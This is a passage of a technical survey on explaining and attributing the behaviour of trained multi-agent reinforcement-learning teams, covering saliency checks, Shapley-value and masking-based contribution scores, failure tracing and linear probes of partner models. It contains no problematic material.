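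A map may also mostly reflect the picture rather than the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the regions of a convolutional layer by their gradients, passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back, barely changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later reported in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that many LRP rules, including the one with α = 1 and β = 0, are nearly insensitive to the weights of later layers. Beylier and colleagues used that rule for their Atari and Pong agents.

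Beylier and colleagues have a partial answer. The 50 inputs never change, so a shift in attention during training has to come from the weights. They also reproduced their main Atari and Pong patterns with gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and perturbations. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the failures in the randomisation tests came from the tasks Adebayo and colleagues had chosen, not from the methods. But when Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, it drew much more attention even before training. An attention profile from a single trained agent therefore reflects both what the agent learned and the size of objects on the screen.

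All of these agents learned alone. Even the opponent in the custom Pong games was a script that followed the ball. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André) also develops its version of LRP for single agents.

### What researchers have tried on teams

It isn't clear that anyone has run LRP or integrated gradients on the frozen policies of a trained team and checked the result. In similar published work, some researchers have tested other attribution methods on team policies, and some have applied LRP or integrated gradients to the critic.

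*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* is an example of the former. It trained predators and prey together, and the prey learned to herd although nothing rewarded them for it. SHAP, run on observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps, assigned the most weight in steering to the relative position of the nearest predator. Prey retrained without their neighbours' orientation as an input still herded, but those retrained without relative positions did not.

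Retraining shows which information the agents need to learn the behaviour, but not which information the original policy was using, since the retrained prey have different weights and might have found a substitute. SHAP also gave left–right and up–down positions different scores, even though direction makes no difference in that environment.

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, scored the links between agents. Their agents used a graph attention network, in which each agent combines messages from its teammates using learned weights:

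h_i′ = Σ_j α_ij φ(h_j).

Here φ(h_j) is the transformed message from agent j and α_ij is the weight that agent i gives it. Kailas and colleagues compared three explainers. Attention Explainer reports the weights α_ij. GNNExplainer searches for a soft mask over the links that preserves as much information as possible about the output. GraphMask keeps or drops each link entirely. The tasks were navigating to separate goals, passing through a gap in formation, and searching for a landmark. They used teams of three, four or five agents and ran each condition 50 times.

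A good explanation should pick out links that are both necessary and sufficient. Kailas and colleagues therefore scored each explanation by how far the output moved when they removed the chosen links, minus how far it moved when they kept only those links. GNNExplainer did best on this measure and GraphMask worst. On a separate measure of faithfulness, Attention Explainer did slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four.

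Attention weights became the best explanation only after Kailas and colleagues changed the training to make each agent concentrate on fewer teammates. This change can be made when training a new team, but it doesn't help explain one that is already trained. The researchers report little or no loss in performance, although the results vary a lot. In the four-agent passage task, the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1 while the success rate rose from 0.69 to 1.0.

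Their measures also share a weakness with many attribution tests. An agent that has always received messages from every teammate may behave strangely when some messages are missing, and this could account for part of the measured change.

On the critic's side, Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide credit during training. Their method, QPD, follows the actual episode instead of a straight line to zero. It goes from the team's current observations and actions to those at the next step, and so on to the end, where the value should be 0. The differences between neighbouring steps cancel, which leaves

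Q_tot = (agent 1's scores) + ... + (agent N's scores).

Each agent's total then serves as the target for its own value network. Over 12 runs on a StarCraft map with eight units a side, QPD reached a median win rate of 85%, against 16% for QMIX. On easier maps the two were close, with QMIX sometimes slightly ahead. Training became unstable when the shares were estimated coarsely, with only one or two interpolation points between steps, but five points did about as well as 25. These results show that the shares are useful for training, but not that they are correct. The results also concern the critic, not the trained policies.

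Singh and Rosman propose a similar use for LRP in *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation*, aimed at teams with more agents than the task needs. They separate learning the team's value from producing local rewards, and use LRP to produce the local rewards.

### Passing relevance between agents

Poupart and colleagues suggest "designing specific relevance propagation rules" to measure what each agent contributes, but they don't propose any. Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on one agent's policy stops at that agent's inputs. When an input is a message from another agent, a new rule could continue propagating relevance back through the sender's network.

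If t is a message from robot B, B might compute it as t = ReLU(2d − s), where d = 1 means that B is inside the corridor and s = 1 means that it is about to leave. When both are 1, B sends t = 1. The −3 on A's teammate input then splits into −6 for d and +3 for s. Together with +2 for A's goal and −4 for the lamp, the total is still −5. At a minimum, a rule for propagating relevance through messages would have to ensure that the relevance leaving the receiver through a message equals the relevance entering the sender.

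Relevance is harder to propagate through real communication. In the graph attention layer above, a rule could divide relevance in proportion to α_ij φ(h_j), but the weights α_ij also depend on the agents' states. If the rule treats the weights as fixed, it assigns relevance to a teammate's message but doesn't explain why the receiver weighted that message heavily. Some agents also convert their messages to discrete symbols when they act, and relevance can't be divided proportionally through that step.

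The combined value Q_tot is the natural starting point for assigning credit within a team, but conservation alone does not make the shares meaningful. If a VDN team adds Q_1 = 4 and Q_2 = 1, LRP gives agent 1 four fifths of the credit. Subtracting 3 from all of agent 1's values and adding 3 to all of agent 2's changes neither the total nor any action, but agent 2 now gets the four fifths. Training does not determine these offsets, so any rule for agent contributions would also need a reference point, such as the value each agent would have had with a default action. Shapley values avoid the problem because they compare what the team earns with and without an agent.

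### Behaviour over many steps

An attribution map covers one decision. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning (2019)* argues that such explanations leave out the actions an agent is expected to take next, so a supervisor can't use them to judge the policy as a whole. Averaging many maps, as Beylier and colleagues did, shows what an agent usually relies on, and clustering them can help find shortcuts, but neither method shows the order in which the agent makes its decisions.

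In a recurrent policy, relevance can be traced back through the memory to earlier observations. This might show, for instance, that a robot is waiting because of a lamp it saw three steps ago. Relevance cannot be traced through the environment, because no network weight connects robot A's earlier action to robot B's reaction or to what A observed next.

The jam between two robots in the middle of the corridor is also missing from the maps. For both robots, LRP gives +2 to the goal and 0 to everything else.

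SHAP had the same limit in the study of herding prey. The study then placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at every position in the arena and recorded how the policy would steer it. The steering flipped sharply along the line where two predators were equally near, and the real prey gathered along that line, a pattern that no single map of input scores had shown.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) extends attribution over time for robot policies that take images and language as input. It divides an episode into phases, treats each kind of input in each phase as a block, and reruns the policy in its environment with different blocks altered. The scores therefore include effects on later states and observations. In a team, the other agents would also respond during a rerun, so the scores would depend on which partners were present.

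## Measuring each agent's contribution and how failures spread

Relevance scores don't measure an action's effects on the environment, so they can't show how much an agent helped its team or whether its mistake caused another agent's. To study such effects, researchers change what one agent does in a simulator, let the others respond, and compare the outcomes. Most of the measures below don't require access to the internals of the frozen policies, but the method for tracing a failure to its source uses gradients from the policies and from a critic.

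### The Shapley value

Suppose that robots A, B and C deliver packages in a warehouse. A and B earn a reward of 10 together and all three earn 12, but every other group earns 0, because A and B can't deliver anything without each other. A simple way to score a robot is to remove it and see how much reward the team loses. By this method C scores 12 − 10 = 2, while A and B each score 12. The scores add up to 26, more than twice what the team earned.

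The Shapley value divides the team's reward among the robots without counting any of it twice. To compute it, we add robots to the team one at a time, credit each with the rise in reward when it joins, and average each robot's credit over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 2 |
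| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5.67 | 0.67 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 12. For n agents the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over all groups without agent i, |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is the reward it earns. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i. Robot C adds something only when A and B are already there, which happens in 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 of the orders, so its value is 2/3.

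The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a team's reward among its agents that has four properties. The agents' values add up to the team's reward, an agent that never adds anything gets 0, interchangeable agents get equal values, and if the reward is the sum of two parts, each agent's value is the sum of its values for those parts.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A team of n agents has 2^n possible groups, which is over a million for 20 agents, and each group has to play many episodes if the environment has any randomness. An investigator can sample groups instead, but the sampling has to follow the weights in the formula, for example by drawing a random joining order each time. Sampling every group equally often would give A and B 5.5 each and C 0.5, which no longer add up to 12.

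### What it means to remove an agent

In game theory, a player can stay out of the game, but a trained agent usually can't, because most simulators have a fixed number of agents and the other policies need observations of all of them as input. The investigator therefore leaves the agent in place and makes it do nothing (a "no-op" action), act at random, or follow another policy.

This choice affects the Shapley values. Suppose robot C stands in the corridor when it does nothing, so A and B have to squeeze past and earn 4 instead of 10. With v(AB) = 4, C's Shapley value rises from 0.67 to 2.67 because C now gets credit for not being in the way, and the values for A and B fall to 4.67 each.

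Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three ways to replace an absent agent's actions in Harvest, a game where agents collect apples from trees that stop producing if the agents pick every apple. The absent agent did nothing, acted at random or copied the action of a randomly chosen teammate. The contribution values from doing nothing differed from those from copying by 73.1 points on average. The six agents together earned about 450, so an equal share would have been 75. The values from random and copied actions differed by only 20.5 on average.

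Heuillet and colleagues recommend having the excluded agent do nothing, because agents that move at random can strip trees or run into walls, and the resulting losses distort every agent's estimated contribution. But an idle agent can also get in the way, as robot C did. Its teammates may never have encountered an idle partner in training, so part of the lost reward may come from their responding poorly to one.

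### Shapley values for trained teams

Heuillet and colleagues estimated an agent's value by running many pairs of episodes, one with a random group that included the agent and one with the same group without it, and averaging the difference in reward. They first tested this on five trained teams of three predators chasing one prey. When the predators were equally fast, the estimates were within 5% of the exact Shapley values on average.

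They then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, against 1.3 for the prey. The faster a predator was, the more prey it caught and the higher its Shapley value. Because the experimenters had set the speeds, they knew roughly which order to expect. The estimates were again close for the two faster predators, with an average error of 8%. The error for the slowest was 53%, mostly because its true value was near 0, which makes any small difference a large percentage.

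The result in Harvest was more useful. Five of the six agents had similar values, and the sixth, which recordings showed wandering without picking apples, had a value near 0. Heuillet and colleagues then deleted that agent from the map, which avoids the problem of leaving an idle body there. The team's reward stayed at about 450, so the score had correctly identified an agent the team could do without.

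This kind of analysis is slow. It took about ten hours on a six-core processor for Harvest with five agents and 1,000 samples. The values are also averages over many episodes, so they can't show why an agent did something at a particular moment or what went wrong in one run. Poupart and colleagues suggested relevance propagation as a substitute that needs less computation, but they did not test it.

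### Agent Importance

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, went back to removing one agent at a time from the full team, but for only a single step. At every step they copy the environment once for each agent. The real environment receives all the chosen actions and returns the reward r^t. In agent i's copy, agent i does nothing while the others act as planned, which gives the reward r^t_−i. Agent Importance is the average difference over T steps:

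AI_i = (1/T) Σ_t (r^t − r^t_−i).

This takes one extra environment step per agent, so the added computation grows in proportion to team size. When Mahjoub and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for 20 agents, a single step took about two hours.

Agent Importance was tested mainly in Level-Based Foraging, where agents gather food and can load an item only if the levels of the agents next to it are high enough. In one version, three agents had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, so the third should contribute most. Agent Importance recovered this order for teams trained with four algorithms, including QMIX and MAPPO. In ordinary foraging and in a simulated warehouse, it also correlated strongly with the Shapley values and with each agent's individual reward, which the simulator recorded but did not show the agents. The Shapley values matched the ranking by individual reward somewhat more consistently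 than Agent Importance did.

Agent Importance and the Shapley value agree in these games, but they may not agree elsewhere. If two agents next to an item both try to load it, and either could load it alone, removing one doesn't change the reward. Agent Importance therefore gives each agent 0 for that step, while the Shapley value gives each half the reward.

The score also misses actions that help the team later. In the warehouse, the team receives a reward only when a robot delivers a shelf, so a robot that moved aside ten steps earlier gets no credit for it. Waiting is even harder to credit. If robot A waits so that B can leave the corridor, replacing A's action with "do nothing" doesn't change the action, so the difference must be 0.

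Mahjoub and colleagues used the score to investigate why MAA2C, an actor-critic method without MAPPO's limit on the size of updates, did better than MAPPO at foraging. MAA2C's average normalised return there was 0.95, against 0.85 for MAPPO, but in the warehouse MAPPO scored 0.83 and MAA2C only 0.41. On one foraging task, importance was more evenly spread among the MAA2C agents, which the researchers suggest explains their better results. On another task, teams that shared parameters also had more even scores than teams that didn't. Both comparisons of importance use a single training run, and the researchers didn't vary how evenly the agents contributed to see whether performance changed. Collecting more food might itself make a team's scores more even.

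### Learning which agents can act at random

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, December 2024) introduced EMAI, a method that scores each agent's importance at each step and accounts for later effects. EMAI needs to query the trained policies but does not need access to their weights or value functions.

The investigator trains a second set of agents, called masking agents, one for each member of the frozen team. At each step a masking agent sees its partner's observation and either leaves the partner's action alone or replaces it with a random one. Training pushes the masking agents towards two goals:

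- keep the team's expected reward close to its original level, which Chen and colleagues estimated from 500 episodes
- replace as many actions as possible, with a bonus β for each

The masking agents therefore learn to replace actions where doing so does little harm. The less likely a masking agent is to replace its agent's action, the more important that agent is at that moment. The masking agents train together, using a mixing network like QMIX's, so that their choices can reflect dependencies within the team.

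Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. They compared it with StateMask, a similar method for single agents that they applied to one agent at a time, and with two ways of ranking agents from inside the trained networks, one by individual values and one by gradients of the action's log-probability. At each step they randomised the action of the agent that a method ranked highest. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked by chance,

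fidelity = |R_e − R_o| / |R_r − R_o|,

where R_o is the original reward, R_e the reward after the chosen agents acted at random and R_r the reward after randomly picked agents did. A ratio of 1 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

EMAI had the highest ratio on all seven tasks, by 11% to 118%. In a StarCraft battle with a team of 27 agents, the other methods' ratios were close to or below 1. The poor result for individual values is unsurprising, since methods like QMIX don't train them to be comparable between agents.

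This test favours EMAI because it measures the effects of random actions, which EMAI's masking agents learn from. Chen and colleagues also tried two other interventions. Adding noise to the observations of the top-ranked agent in the 27-agent battle reduced reward by 1.41 with EMAI's ranking and by at most 0.48 with the others. Replacing the top-ranked agent's action with one that had worked in a similar situation raised reward in a football counter-attack by 1.44 with EMAI and by 0.07 with the best of the other rankings. On one navigation task the gain was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 1.11, so that result is less convincing.

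Thirty-six people compared the explanations in recorded games, and 75% thought EMAI's matched their intuition better. This makes EMAI easier to use, but people's intuitions about which agents mattered may be wrong.

None of these tests has a known correct ranking. EMAI's objective can also treat equivalent agents differently. If either of two robots could do a job alone, the masking agents can earn their bonus by randomising one robot's actions and leaving the other's unchanged, so only the second looks important.

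*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) trains masks and policies together and lets the agents share the masks' results. In one football scenario, randomising the steps the method picked lowered reward by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for EMAI. But the method changes training, so it doesn't explain an existing team, and some of the difference may come from the policies themselves.

### Scoring cooperation from policies alone

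All these measures need a reward, which may be unavailable after deployment. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) propose scores that need only the policies and the recorded states. They use "instrumental empowerment" to mean the greatest influence one agent's action could have on what its teammates do next. Their Intended Cooperation Values (ICVs) measure the influence of the actions the agents actually took.

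The agents act at the same time, so Selmonaj and colleagues first separate their effects. They start from the state before a joint move and update one agent at a time in a random order. After each update, they run the policies of the agents not yet updated on the new state and compare the outputs with those from just before the update. They average the changes over many steps and orders, much as the Shapley value averages a player's contribution over the orders in which a team can form.

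One version of the score measures how certain the other agents are about what to do. For agent j with |A_j| possible actions,

certainty = log |A_j| − H(π_j),

where H is the entropy of its action probabilities, which is highest when all the actions are equally likely. Suppose that robot B enters the corridor or waits with probability 0.5 each. Its entropy is 1 bit and its certainty is 0. If robot A steps aside and B now enters with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so A gets a credit of 0.53.

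A second version measures how closely the policies of agents i and j agree. It puts both policies in one agent's position, then in the other's, and compares their action probabilities each time. Agent i gets credit if its move makes the two policies more alike.

The score can be the same whether robot A helps or hinders robot B, because more certainty isn't always good for the agent that has it. If A blocks the corridor instead, B may wait with probability 0.9, and A again gets a score of 0.53.

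Selmonaj and colleagues checked their scores against changes in the value that a learned critic assigned to each state. In a foraging game where all the agents must surround the same apple, certainty and value tended to rise together over 500 episodes, while the number of worthwhile actions fell. This supports their idea that a clear next move can help an agent more than having several worthwhile actions to choose from.

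In a game of tag, however, the prey became more certain as predators approached, even though its value was low, probably because it had to flee. The predators did better by staying flexible around prey. In football, played by a strong existing policy, the scores did not strictly follow value within a single match, but averaged over 50 matches, effects on the attacking players' certainty correlated with effects on value. The scores partly show who affects whom, but judging whether an effect was good for the team requires knowledge of the game.

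The in-between states are another weakness, because when agents move simultaneously, none of them ever sees a state in which only some of the others have moved. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind these states may hold only in simple environments. They also assume that agents see the full state, and warn that the scores may be less accurate when agents don't.

### Finding where a failure began

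When a team fails, the first agent to behave oddly may not be the one that caused the failure. Robot A might drift slightly off course without any visible problem, forcing robot B to brake hard to avoid it. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for finding the original source, called Patient-0. The first stage flags an agent's odd behavior, and the second checks whether another agent caused it.

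**Stage 1: detect an unstable policy.** For each agent, the method takes the action a* that the policy currently prefers and defines a cost

J_i(o) = −log π_i(a* | o),

which is low when the policy is confident in a*. It then changes the observation o by a small amount η and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. The difference is the Taylor remainder,

L_i = J_i(o + η) − [J_i(o) + ∇J_i(o) · η].

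The remainder is large when the cost curves sharply, so that a small change in what the agent sees has a disproportionate effect on its policy. For a policy with two actions, suppose η raises the score of the preferred action relative to the other by 0.2. If the policy chose that action with probability 0.88, the remainder is about 0.002. If the probability was 0.55, the remainder is about 0.005, because the two actions were closer to equally likely.

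Some agents are often undecided in normal operation, so Shefin and colleagues record each agent's usual range of remainders in fault-free rollouts. In a failed run, the first agent whose remainder leaves its usual range is the suspected source of the failure.

**Stage 2: trace the failure upstream.** This stage uses agent i's critic, Q_i, which takes the state and everyone's actions as input. The method treats −Q_i as a cost and takes its first and second derivatives with respect to another agent's action a_j:

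g = ∂(−Q_i)/∂a_j and H = ∂²(−Q_i)/∂a_j².

The length of g is the strength of j's influence on i at that moment. The sign of

D = gᵀHg

indicates whether the effect speeds up or levels off as the deviation grows. For example, let a_j be a single number with g = 2. A deviation of 0.5 would raise the cost by 1 if the critic were a straight line. With H = 6, D is 24 and the cost rises by 1.75, so the critic amplifies the deviation. With H = −2, D is −8 and the cost rises by only 0.75, so the critic dampens it.

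For each possible source j, the method looks at a short window before the alarm and keeps only the steps where D is positive. It adds up how far j's Taylor remainder was from its normal average on those steps, giving recent ones more weight. It then moves from the suspect to the agent with the highest total and repeats from there. The search stops when no remaining influence is large enough or the path would loop back.

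In one run with five agents, an attack on agent 3 lasted from step 5 to step 8, but Stage 1 flagged agent 1 at step 7. Agent 3's remainder had stayed fairly low. The search correctly traced the source from agent 1 back to agent 3. The method can also draw the result as a graph, with arrows showing the strength, timing and frequency of amplified influence between agents.

### How reliable the failure traces are

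Shefin and colleagues caused the failures with an attack that forces a chosen agent to take harmful actions, so they knew which agent they had attacked in every run. They used 500 episodes of Simple Spread, in which three or five agents move to separate landmarks, and 100 episodes of a StarCraft battle with three units on each side. They trained the teams with MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes all agents' actions as input, and with HATRPO, which limits how far each update can change a policy.

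| Task | Training | Stage 1 alone | Wrong first alarms corrected | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

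The final accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% is far above guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three agents and a fifth with five. Stage 1 accounts for most of this accuracy. The correction rates cover only runs where an agent downstream of the attack raised the first alarm, and with five agents Stage 2 corrected fewer than half of those runs. Shefin and colleagues attribute this to the weaker, more diffuse influence between agents in Spread.

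The StarCraft result for MADDPG is lower than expected from the correction rate. If all of Stage 1's errors had been downstream alarms, correcting 70.8% of them would have raised accuracy from 84.0% to about 95%. It rose to only 88.2%, so either many of the errors were not downstream alarms or Stage 2 replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

A separate experiment tested whether the derivatives identify moments when one agent is especially able to disturb another. In each pair of runs, Shefin and colleagues attacked the same agent with the same strength, once when its influence was strong and amplifying and once when it was weak and not amplifying. If the derivatives identify these moments, the other agent should stay unstable for longer when the influence is strong and amplifying. This happened in 71% to 82% of the pairs in Spread, but in StarCraft it happened in only 59.7% with HATRPO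 and 54.5% with MADDPG, little better than chance.

The measure matched damage to the team's reward much less closely. With three MADDPG agents in Spread, the attack it rated as critical reduced reward more than the other attack in 48.4% of the pairs. Shefin and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure finds vulnerabilities that don't show up in reward. It could also mean that much of the instability the measure finds doesn't matter for the task.

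The method assumes that each episode has a single point of failure. If two robots broke down independently, the trace would still follow one path to one source. The method also needs a critic that takes every agent's actions as input. HATRPO learns only the value of a state, so the researchers had to fit an extra critic to recorded runs of the frozen team. For those teams, the trace depends on how well this extra critic, which was not used to train the agents, has learned their effects on each other.

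Second derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a critic made only of ReLU units, so the critic needs smoother units or a smooth treatment of the actions. Discrete actions need a smooth treatment in any case, because a derivative with respect to a choice between "left" and "right" is undefined.

Shefin and colleagues report no competing method for finding Patient-0, saying that earlier detectors look for anomalies without identifying the first source. However, with a frozen policy and a full record, an investigator could rerun the policy on each logged observation and look for the first action it would be unlikely to choose. This should work well when an attacker overrides an agent's actions, as in these experiments. It would fail if the fault was in the policy's weights, because the rerun would repeat the fault. It would also miss a faulty sensor, because the policy would have responded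 normally to a wrong observation. The gradient method might be more useful for these faults, but the experiments did not include them.

### Contribution, influence and origin

A robot can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In the warehouse example, robot C has a Shapley value of only 0.67, but if it breaks down in the corridor, it can still stop both of the others and be the origin of the failure. Robot A has a Shapley value of 5.67, but it may do nothing wrong in that run. If C's breakdown also leaves A and B certain that they should wait, C gets a high score for influence on its teammates while the team earns nothing.

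| Measure | What it estimates | What it requires | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Heuillet and colleagues | Average gain in reward when an agent joins | Simulator and many episodes | Speeds set in advance; deletion of one agent |
| Agent Importance, Mahjoub and colleagues | Reward lost in the same step when an agent does nothing | Simulator that can be copied | Levels set in advance; individual rewards; Shapley values |
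| EMAI, Chen and colleagues | Harm to reward from an agent's random actions | Simulator and extra training | Effects of random actions, noise and patches |
| ICV, Selmonaj and colleagues | Change in other agents' certainty or agreement | Policies and full states | Estimates from a learned critic |
| Failure tracing, Shefin and colleagues | Agent where instability began | Policy gradients, a critic and fault-free runs | Attacks on a known agent |

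Only the failure traces were tested on injected faults with a known source. The speeds and levels set by Heuillet et al. and Mahjoub et al. give an expected order of contribution, but not exact amounts. Tests of EMAI show that its choices affect reward, and the ICV results agree only partly with another network's estimates.

A high score on any of these measures also doesn't show that the agents coordinate, which has to be tested separately. For example, two robots that deliver packages in different rooms can both have large Shapley values without ever responding to each other.

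## Decoding activations: models of partners, roles and teams

A robot that lets its partner through a corridor may be tracking where the partner is heading, or it may be following a fixed rule that happens to suit that partner. The team can earn the same reward either way. To investigate, researchers can record a frozen policy's activations and try to decode facts about the other agents from them. Linear probes are trained to predict a quantity chosen beforehand, while sparse autoencoders split activations into features without labels. Researchers could also use activations to group agents by role.

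### Linear probes

A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. For a number, such as a partner's speed, the prediction is

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a choice between classes, such as three possible goals, the probe computes one score of this kind per class and picks the highest. Training adjusts only w and b, so the policy stays as it is.

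To collect the data, the investigator runs the agents for many episodes, saves h at every step and takes the correct answers from the simulator, which has the full state. Some answers, such as where a partner ends up, are known only when an episode ends, so the investigator attaches them to the earlier steps afterwards.

The test data must come from different episodes than the training data. Consecutive steps look almost alike, and a partner's speed may stay the same for a whole episode. If an episode's steps are split between training and test data, the probe can learn to recognise the episode instead of the speed.

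The correct labels for a probe can also depend on the policy. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes at several points in the training of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban alone. The probes for each version of the agent needed separate training and test data, because the concepts they decoded depended on the agent's behaviour.

Probes are usually linear because a larger decoder could work out the answer itself from other information in the activations, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the layer already represents the answer in a simple form. When a linear probe fails, the network may lack the information or may hold it in a form the probe can't read. In *SkyNet* (2026), for example, probes on a network that plays a multiplayer card game did worse than always guessing the average at predicting the sum of an opponent's hidden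 cards.

### Controls for a probe

A probe can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what the agent learned. Each of these controls rules out one of them:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | One answer is right most of the time |
| Probe the raw observations | The input already shows the answer plainly |
| Probe an untrained network of the same design | Any random mixture of the inputs would do |
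| Give each partner or object a random label | The probe memorises cases one by one |

In a control task, researchers train the probe on random labels. If it learns them nearly as well as the real labels, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the activations encode the property being probed.

None of these controls helps when two quantities always occur together, as the teammate and the lamp did in robot A's training. In those rollouts, a probe on h3 predicts both perfectly, although h3 doesn't depend on the lamp. The mistake shows up only in an empty corridor with the lamp on, where h3 is 0 and the probe predicts that the lamp is off.

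Even the correct reading doesn't explain anything robot A does, because the outgoing weight of h3 is 0. We need a causal test, such as activation patching, to find out whether a policy uses the information a probe can decode.

### Decoding partners' goals and future events

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) applied probes to a team of three agents trained together with MADDPG to cover three landmarks, one each. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the agents, ran them for another 4,000 episodes and kept a quarter of these to test the probes. At each of the 25 time steps, a separate probe used one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering.

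The probes' high accuracy on ordinary MADDPG agents was misleading. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes where each landmark had exactly one agent, so a probe could score well by always predicting landmark 3, whatever the activations. Agents 1 and 2 had not learned to adapt to their partners either. When agent 1 played with two scripted agents that went straight to landmarks 1 and 2, the team covered all three landmarks in only 3% of episodes.

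The researchers therefore used agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, which prevented fixed preferences. Probes on the first hidden layer predicted a partner's landmark with 50–70% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. Accuracy was somewhat lower for probes on the second hidden layer and the raw observations, and close to chance for probes on the actions.

These agents had no memory, so the first layer can't add information to the current observation and only makes the partner's goal easier to read. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model each other's intentions, but the partner's landmark may depend mostly on who is closest to what, and an agent might work that out just to choose its own landmark. They also didn't probe an untrained network. A random hidden layer would turn the observation's 14 numbers into 128 nonlinear combinations, and a linear probe might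 read goals more easily from those too.

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, an informal blog post, describes a similar test on two MAPPO agents with memory. Each agent had to reach a private goal through one of three corridors. At the start of an episode, a probe on one agent predicted the other's goal at chance level, with an F1 score of 0.344, where 1 is perfect. By step five the score was 0.903. The agent may have inferred the goal from its partner's movements, but the partner may also have been close enough to its corridor by then for the observations alone to reveal the goal. The post gives no score for a probe on the observations. Adding the probe's direction to the activations barely changed what the agent did. The post calls the agents' shared weights a massive confound, since the partner's intent may be readable only because both run the same network.

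Two earlier projects used decoders on much larger agents. For *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams. They fitted linear classifiers to the agents' activations for 200 yes-or-no features, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", and credited an agent with knowledge of a feature if the classifier predicted it accurately. By this definition, h3 would count as robot A's knowledge of its teammate even though the robot doesn't use it. The classifier for whether both flags were lying away from base scored 91% on their agent, compared with 70% on an agent trained by self-play and 50% for guessing. They also found a single unit that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Earlier in training,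 this knowledge was spread across many units.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tried to decode the future. OpenAI Five was a team of five recurrent networks that played the strategy game Dota 2. Their decoders learned to predict a label that depends on how soon an event, such as the destruction of a tower, will happen:

y_t = max(γ y_{t+1}, x_t),

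where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for every frame before that. With γ = 1 − 1/900, it is about 0.37 when the event is 900 frames away.

The decoders often predicted events 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, they predicted an attack on the central towers 55 seconds before the team was ready to carry it out. Raiman and colleagues interpret this as planning. However, the decoders also predicted the enemy's objectives, which can't be the agents' own plans. Activations that encode who is stronger and where everyone is could support both kinds of prediction. The decoders were also multi-layer networks, so they may have done some of the forecasting themselves.

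### When agents form models of their partners

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) compares agents trained under different conditions to find out when partner models form. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. Only one cook was learning, and its partners had frozen policies, so applying the results to teams that learn together is an extrapolation.

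A partner could either put ingredients in the pot or serve the soup. Its speed at each job depended on a cooldown, the number of steps between its actions. In training, Mon-Williams and colleagues drew the two cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The learning agent couldn't observe these numbers, but it had an extra action that set the partner's job. To assign jobs well, it had to find out how fast each partner was at each job.

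The agent itself had a fixed cooldown of 2. When the researchers made it faster, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn the task. They used five layouts, none larger than five tiles by five, trained each agent five times per layout and kept the best run. There were three baselines:

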